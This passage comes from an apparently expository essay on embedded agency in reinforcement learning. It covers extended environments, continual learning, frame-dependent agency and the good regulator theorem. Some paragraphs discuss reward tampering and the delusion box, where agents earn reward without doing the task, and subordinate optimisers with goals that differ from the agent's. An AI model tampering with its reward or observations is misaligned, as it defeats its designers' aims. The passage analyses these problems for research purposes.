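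The reward function then has to decode those beliefs correctly. A model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), but represent it as (0.1, 0.9) after further training. A reward function designed for the old format would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

The agent's model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of gross errors, but a subtler error could persist through ordinary use and still let the agent earn reward without doing the task.

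Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, suitable combinations of these designs remove the agent's motive to tamper, but the designer still has to find a good reward function. Their diagrams also keep some of the separation between agent and environment, because each decision is a node that the agent sets freely, as if its choices came from outside the world.

### A chooser made of the same material

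*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game that he can affect only through the controls, and AIXI is a good theoretical model of agents like him. Emmy lives inside her environment and is made of the same pieces as the rest of it.

Alexei could in principle keep a complete model of the game in his head, but Emmy would have to model an environment that includes her own head. AIXI has an extreme form of this difficulty. It is not computable, so none of the computable environments in its mixture can contain it.

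Choosing an action is also harder for Emmy. AIXI's formula takes each action as a free input and predicts what would follow. An agent that knows its own program might instead look for proofs about what each choice leads to. Suppose it can take either 5 dollars or 10. If it will take the 5, the statement "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. For some agents of this kind, there is a proof of that statement. If such an agent finds this proof first, it takes the 5, which makes the statement true.

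While searching for a good plan, Emmy may start smaller optimisers as subroutines, perhaps unintentionally. These can also cause trouble if they become powerful and their goals differ from hers. In Klopf's theory, every brain is in a somewhat similar position, since each neuron seeks its own excitation.

### Environments that read the agent's program

If an agent's program is an object in the world, other parts of the world can respond to it directly. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines an *extended environment* as a function μ(π, h, a) that receives the agent's program π as well as the history h and the newest action a. Such an environment can simulate the agent and base rewards on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

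Two agents can then behave identically and get different scores. For example, one agent's program presses left after every history. The other's does the same, except that it would press right after one particular history that begins with a right press, which never occurs because the agent always presses left. An extended environment can still run each agent's program on that history and give the first agent a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. Legg and Hutter's intelligence score cannot distinguish these agents, but a version that averages over extended environments can.

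Gaines had to fit each of his frustration automata to one agent, or to all agents up to a certain size. A single extended environment can frustrate every deterministic agent by turning on the light only if the action differs from the one that π gives.

The "tempting button" environment is less hostile. A button appears on a quarter of the turns, and the agent's reward is 1 if it pushes the button and −1 if it doesn't. On the other turns, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. The environment simulates what the agent would have done if there had been a button, and gives −1 if it would have pushed and 1 if not. Always pushing averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 a turn, and never pushing averages 0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, and their averages ranged from −0.24 to −0.50. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to push would average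 0. The algorithms are rewarded whenever they push a visible button, and nothing they observe connects the later negative rewards with pushing.

Another of their environments rewards an agent for ignoring rewards. The reward is 1 if the agent acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been 0, and −1 otherwise. An agent that works this out and starts ignoring rewards is still responding to them.

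Alexander and colleagues found a simple change that helps there. The modified agent first checks whether it would have taken the actions in its history. If not, it repeats its first action for ever. The real agent's history always passes the check, so its behaviour in an ordinary environment stays the same. But its simulated copy, whose rewards are all 0, eventually finds an action in the record that it would not have taken, and starts repeating its first action. The environment then rewards the agent's first action, which is easy to learn. In tests that combined this environment with balancing a pole on a cart, the change significantly improved both of the algorithms they tried. It cannot help with the tempting button, where the simulated history differs from the real one only in its latest observation, so the recorded actions pass the check.

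Few physical environments run copies of an agent, but people and other programs try to predict what an agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller prize untouched. Alexander and colleagues point out that once one writes the problem as an extended environment, the best policy is clearly to take only the closed box.

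### Too much to learn

An embedded agent is usually far smaller than its world. Suppose the better button in the two-button box changes according to a fixed timetable with a million entries. An agent with enough memory could learn the whole timetable and then stop learning, but one that can store only a few entries has to keep finding out which button is better, even though the rules never change. Abel and colleagues similarly point out in their paper on plasticity that an agent remembering only its last five observations may find even a deterministic environment unpredictable.

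Finding the right policy and keeping it is the wrong standard for such agents. For compatible adaptation, Gaines required an agent to stay able to adapt, but judged it by what would happen if one task then kept repeating. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues again treat every agent as switching between simpler policies, which together form the *basis*. An agent *reaches* the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like one member of the basis forever. An agent that never reaches the basis is a *continual learning agent*. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all the best available agents are continual learning agents.

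If the basis consists of "always left" and "always right", and the buttons swap their odds with probability 0.001 at each press, either policy earns 0.6 per press in the long run. A Tsetlin automaton with three states per button earns about 0.78, because when its current button becomes the worse one, it switches after about eight presses on average.

Abel and colleagues ran a larger test with ten grid worlds that differed in their walls and rewards. At each step, the environment had a 0.1% chance of switching to another of these worlds, with no signal to the agent. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant learning rate of 0.1 earned more reward than Q-learning whose rate shrank to zero. They call the result unsurprising. The convergence theorem requires shrinking rates, but in a changing environment such rates eventually stop the agent from adapting.

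The definition depends on the basis. If the basis also contained the Tsetlin automaton, the automaton would count as having settled before its first press. Abel and colleagues answer that the choice of basis is not arbitrary in practice because hardware limits it. For a neural network, the natural basis is every setting of its weights, and a continual learner is one that never stops changing them.

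An agent's influence over its surroundings also limits what it can learn from them. Abel and colleagues prove that the sum of plasticity and empowerment over the same stretch of time is bounded, at one bit per step if there are two actions and two observations. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. A prediction-seeking agent with a delusion box has put itself in the same position as the mouse at that end, because it controls its own observations and learns nothing new from them.

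### Where the observer draws the line

When an agent is made of the same material as its environment, something has to determine the boundary between them. The older models assume this boundary from the start. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that the system alone cannot determine it. They argue that each property philosophers and biologists have considered essential to an agent, such as a boundary, a goal and the ability to adapt, holds only relative to a frame of reference. The Tsetlin automaton is an example for adaptation, since whether it ever stops learning depends on the basis.

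Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They build on Ashby and Roger Conant's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The original proof covered only some regulators. Virgo and colleagues prove a version for all regulators in deterministic systems, but with a different conclusion, that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as *having* a model.

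The observer chooses a *good set* G of combined states of agent and environment, much as Ashby chose limits for the essential variables. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the combined system never leaves once inside. When the agent is in state x, the observer can then interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. These beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and observations, and they always imply that the goal is met.

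A thermostat shows how much this leaves to the observer. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one with it off. The thermostat turns the heater off when it senses at least 20 degrees, and on when it senses less. The good set is every state with a temperature from 18 to 21. Two choices of R give two sets of beliefs:

| State of the thermostat | Smallest R | Largest R |
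|---|---|---|
| Heater on | "It is 19 degrees" | "It is 18, 19 or 20 degrees" |
| Heater off | "It is 20 degrees" | "It is 19, 20 or 21 degrees" |

Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the thermostat's wiring makes one more correct than the other. The theorem even applies to a doorstop, which has one state and so one unchanging belief. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the doorstop's model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. In their view, the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system, but the observer supplies the boundary, the goal and the reading of the internal states.

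An agent's hypotheses can also draw the boundary between agent and environment differently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adapts AIXI so that the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. The agent is therefore uncertain about itself as well as the rest of the world, and its choices can be evidence about other agents that run similar programs. Suppose two such agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If an agent believes with probability q that the other will make the same choice as it does, its expected reward is 3q for cooperating and 5 − 4q for defecting, so cooperating is better when q exceeds 5/7. An agent that treated the other's choice as independent of its own would always defect.

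What counts as tampering also depends on where the modeler draws the boundary between agent and environment. Everitt and colleagues note that nothing in a standard Markov decision process counts as tampering with the reward function. In their gridworld, the squares that change the reward values are ordinary squares until somebody interprets them as the reward function and decides that the agent should leave them alone. Sutton and Barto's rule places whatever the agent can't change at will outside the agent. Ring and Orseau's delusion box does whatever the agent tells it to, so by that rule the box is part of the agent, and the reward it delivers doesn't come from the environment.
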